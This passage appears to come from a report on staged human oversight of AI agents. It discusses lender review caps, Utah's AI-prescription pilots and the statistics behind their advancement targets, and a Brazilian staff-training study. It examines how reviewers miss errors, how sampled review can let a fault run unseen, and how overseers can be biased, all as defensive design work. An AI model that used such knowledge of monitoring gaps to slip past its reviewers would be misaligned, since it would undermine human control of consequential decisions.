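Under the original plan, all 20 wrong payouts and refusals took effect each day, and reviewers found 11 of them afterwards. Now the agent prepares 10 wrong ones a day, reviewers stop 7, and 3 take effect. The reviewers catch fewer errors, but they catch them before the money is sent or the applicant reads the letter. The loan officers will also make some mistakes in the other 100 cases.

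If a loan officer needs ten minutes for a case and a reviewer needs three, an agent with a daily cap of 100 cases saves almost 12 hours of staff time a day. That is less than a vendor would promise. Doubling the cap would double the saving, but reviewers would then be approving cases they hadn't read.

The plan also has to work when someone is ill. The cap should fall to 50 when one reviewer is away. When both are away, the agent should stop preparing cases as well as issuing them. Otherwise, reviewers returning after three days would face 300 waiting cases, or 15 hours of approvals, and would be tempted to rush. It is safest if the agent starts only after a reviewer signs in, so that nobody has to remember to switch it off. The software could also limit each reviewer to 20 approvals an hour, since a faster pace would mean less than three minutes a case.

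### Utah's staged schedule

The lender may later want to relax these limits. The US state of Utah has a schedule for doing that in a pilot that runs until October 2027. An app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults, using a questionnaire and a face scan. It can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't offer oral medicines or cover severe acne. Physicians check every prescription at first and only a sample later. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differ on the details of the schedule.

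| Stage | ABC News, quoting the company | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription | A physician approves each prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, daily |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample each week |

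The timing matters because a fault that begins just after a monthly review could run for four weeks before the next one.

The schedule keeps the physicians' workload fairly steady through the first two stages. The first stage covers 100 patients, with two reviews each, and lasts at least four weeks. The second covers the next 400, with one review each, and lasts at least eight. If both take the minimum time, the physicians do 50 reviews a week in each stage. In the third stage they check 10% of prescriptions, so the work grows with the number of patients. A small office could check a fixed number instead, because 200 random checks are about as informative for 20,000 prescriptions as for 2,000.

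To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two targets are easier to meet than they sound. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be as low as 89%. An app with a true rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of meeting the target.

If no serious events occur in 100 patients, the upper limit on the rate of such events is 3%. If none occur in 500, it is 0.6%. A treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of harming nobody among the first 500, so the target is enough to detect common harms but not rare ones. Patients who join on the last day of a stage have no time to develop a side effect, so the state should wait some weeks after the last patient joins before deciding.

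Utah has set higher targets for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The state's Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians check in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Meeting the second target means at most nine disagreements in 1,000, which would put the true disagreement rate below about 1.7%, a much firmer result than 95 agreements in 100.

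By contrast, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists several measures for a broader refill pilot but sets no pass marks. A lender should copy its requirement that the company report how often physicians agree with the AI's refusals as well as its approvals. That could expose wrongful refusals, which stayed hidden in Telangana.

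### What should permit each step

Agreement rates count a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says in its update on the refill pilot that the company also rated each disagreement by medical risk, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". An institution should set a separate, much lower limit for serious errors.

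The physicians' agreement with the app may also be biased. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the physician team overseeing its pilot, so at least one overseer has a stake in the result. Physicians who see the app's choice first may lean towards it. The state could have a few outside physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the app's choice.

Before the lender stops approving every payout in advance, it should have three kinds of evidence:

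- enough checks, corrected for the errors its reviewers miss, to show that serious errors are rare
- a successful test in which staff undo a wrong action
- enough time since the last checked case for harm to appear

To show that fewer than 1% of payouts are wrong, reviewers who spot 70% of errors need to check about 430 payouts and find no errors. At 100 checks a day, this takes just over four days, and an agent that gets one case in ten wrong has practically no chance of passing. For an action that happens twice a week, 430 checks would take four years, so people should keep handling rare actions with serious consequences.

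Moving from reviewing everything afterwards to reviewing a sample requires different evidence, because reviewers will no longer see most errors. The lender should first plant a widespread fault in a test run and confirm that the sample exposes it. It should also write down what would make it return to the previous stage, such as an alarm or a new version of the model. The two accounts of Nolla's schedule give targets only for moving forward.

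Utah's refill pilot shows that a stage can last longer than expected. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) nevertheless wanted the refill pilot suspended immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, state officials replied that they vet each safety plan thoroughly and consult practising specialists. The board's medical concern is valid, because a physician and an AI can agree on every refill while both overlook that the patient needs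 a different medicine.

Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objects to staged schedules in general because they make human review "episodic rather than continuous". They do, and this is a serious problem if harm can build up between samples. But continuous review also fails if reviewers have too many cases to read. Reviewing a good sample is probably the better use of a physician's time for an acne cream, though the same schedule would be reckless for medicines that can kill at the wrong dose.

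Utah's schedule also depends on a supply of physicians. According to the refill company's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least some areas, but the company has more than 100 physicians in the state for its video visits. A small lender's vendor is unlikely to bring its own reviewers.

### Choosing where to start

The World Economic Forum's 2026 guidance aims to help governments fit an agent's job to local conditions. Ommundsen, in *Where should governments start with agentic AI*, describes a framework that rates 70 government functions by the value agents could add and how hard it would be to introduce them responsibly. Half of the functions, including appointment management and document validation, have high or medium readiness. Governments should then adjust the ratings to local conditions, plan for risks before deployment, begin with the readiest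 functions, run small pilots and reassess regularly.

This is sensible advice, and close to what Heeks recommended for older systems. It would lead the lender to let the agent book appointments before letting it pay out loans. But a function can be rated highly because it is high-volume and follows rules, and high volume also overwhelms reviewers. An error in a task that sounds routine, such as document validation, can also deprive someone of a benefit.

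Ommundsen recommends "bounded autonomy", or deciding deliberately what an agent may do and keeping people meaningfully in the loop. Her opening example is a housing application that three agencies assess and approve overnight without any employee logging in. The article doesn't explain how people would stay in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks in general for the same gap, because they list what overseers must do but rarely address whether overseers realistically can do it. The lender could fill this gap by adding to each rating the hours of review the function would need and the hours its staff have available.

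### Training the staff it has

The lender can also change the institution to fit the agent. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 20-hour course for staff in two internal control units of Brazil's Federal District. The course taught them how language models work, how to write instructions for them, and how to remove personal data before using free chatbots. Many staff in the first unit had trained in health but had to write legal documents. Staff reviewed every AI-assisted draft before issuing it.

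Average processing time fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days in the first unit and from 34 to 17 days in the second. The second unit also produced 122 technical reports, up from 66. Gomes concludes that the main barrier had been a lack of training.

The figures don't establish that the training caused the gains, because both compare a unit before and after training, with no untrained unit as a control. The first unit also handled about 10% fewer cases in the second year, which could have shortened the wait by itself. The second unit's caseload rose by 31%, so a lighter load can't explain its gain, but it also received new chatbots loaded with the relevant laws. Gomes discloses that he taught the course, managed both units and signed the report on the first.

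The larger problem for oversight is that the study measured speed and output rather than errors. The first unit reported no AI-related problems, but it might not have noticed a subtle legal mistake. Full review was feasible because there was little to read. The second unit produced 419 documents in 2025, fewer than two per working day, and its chatbots took no actions.

Training could still help the lender's reviewers spot more errors. If a similar course raised their detection rate from 70% to 80%, they would stop eight wrong payouts and refusals a day under the revised plan instead of seven, or about 220 more a year. If they took the course in turns during their review hours, the agent would have to run at half its cap for ten days. That slowdown is worthwhile if the course works, which the lender could test by planting the same number of errors before and after it and comparing how many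 the reviewers catch.
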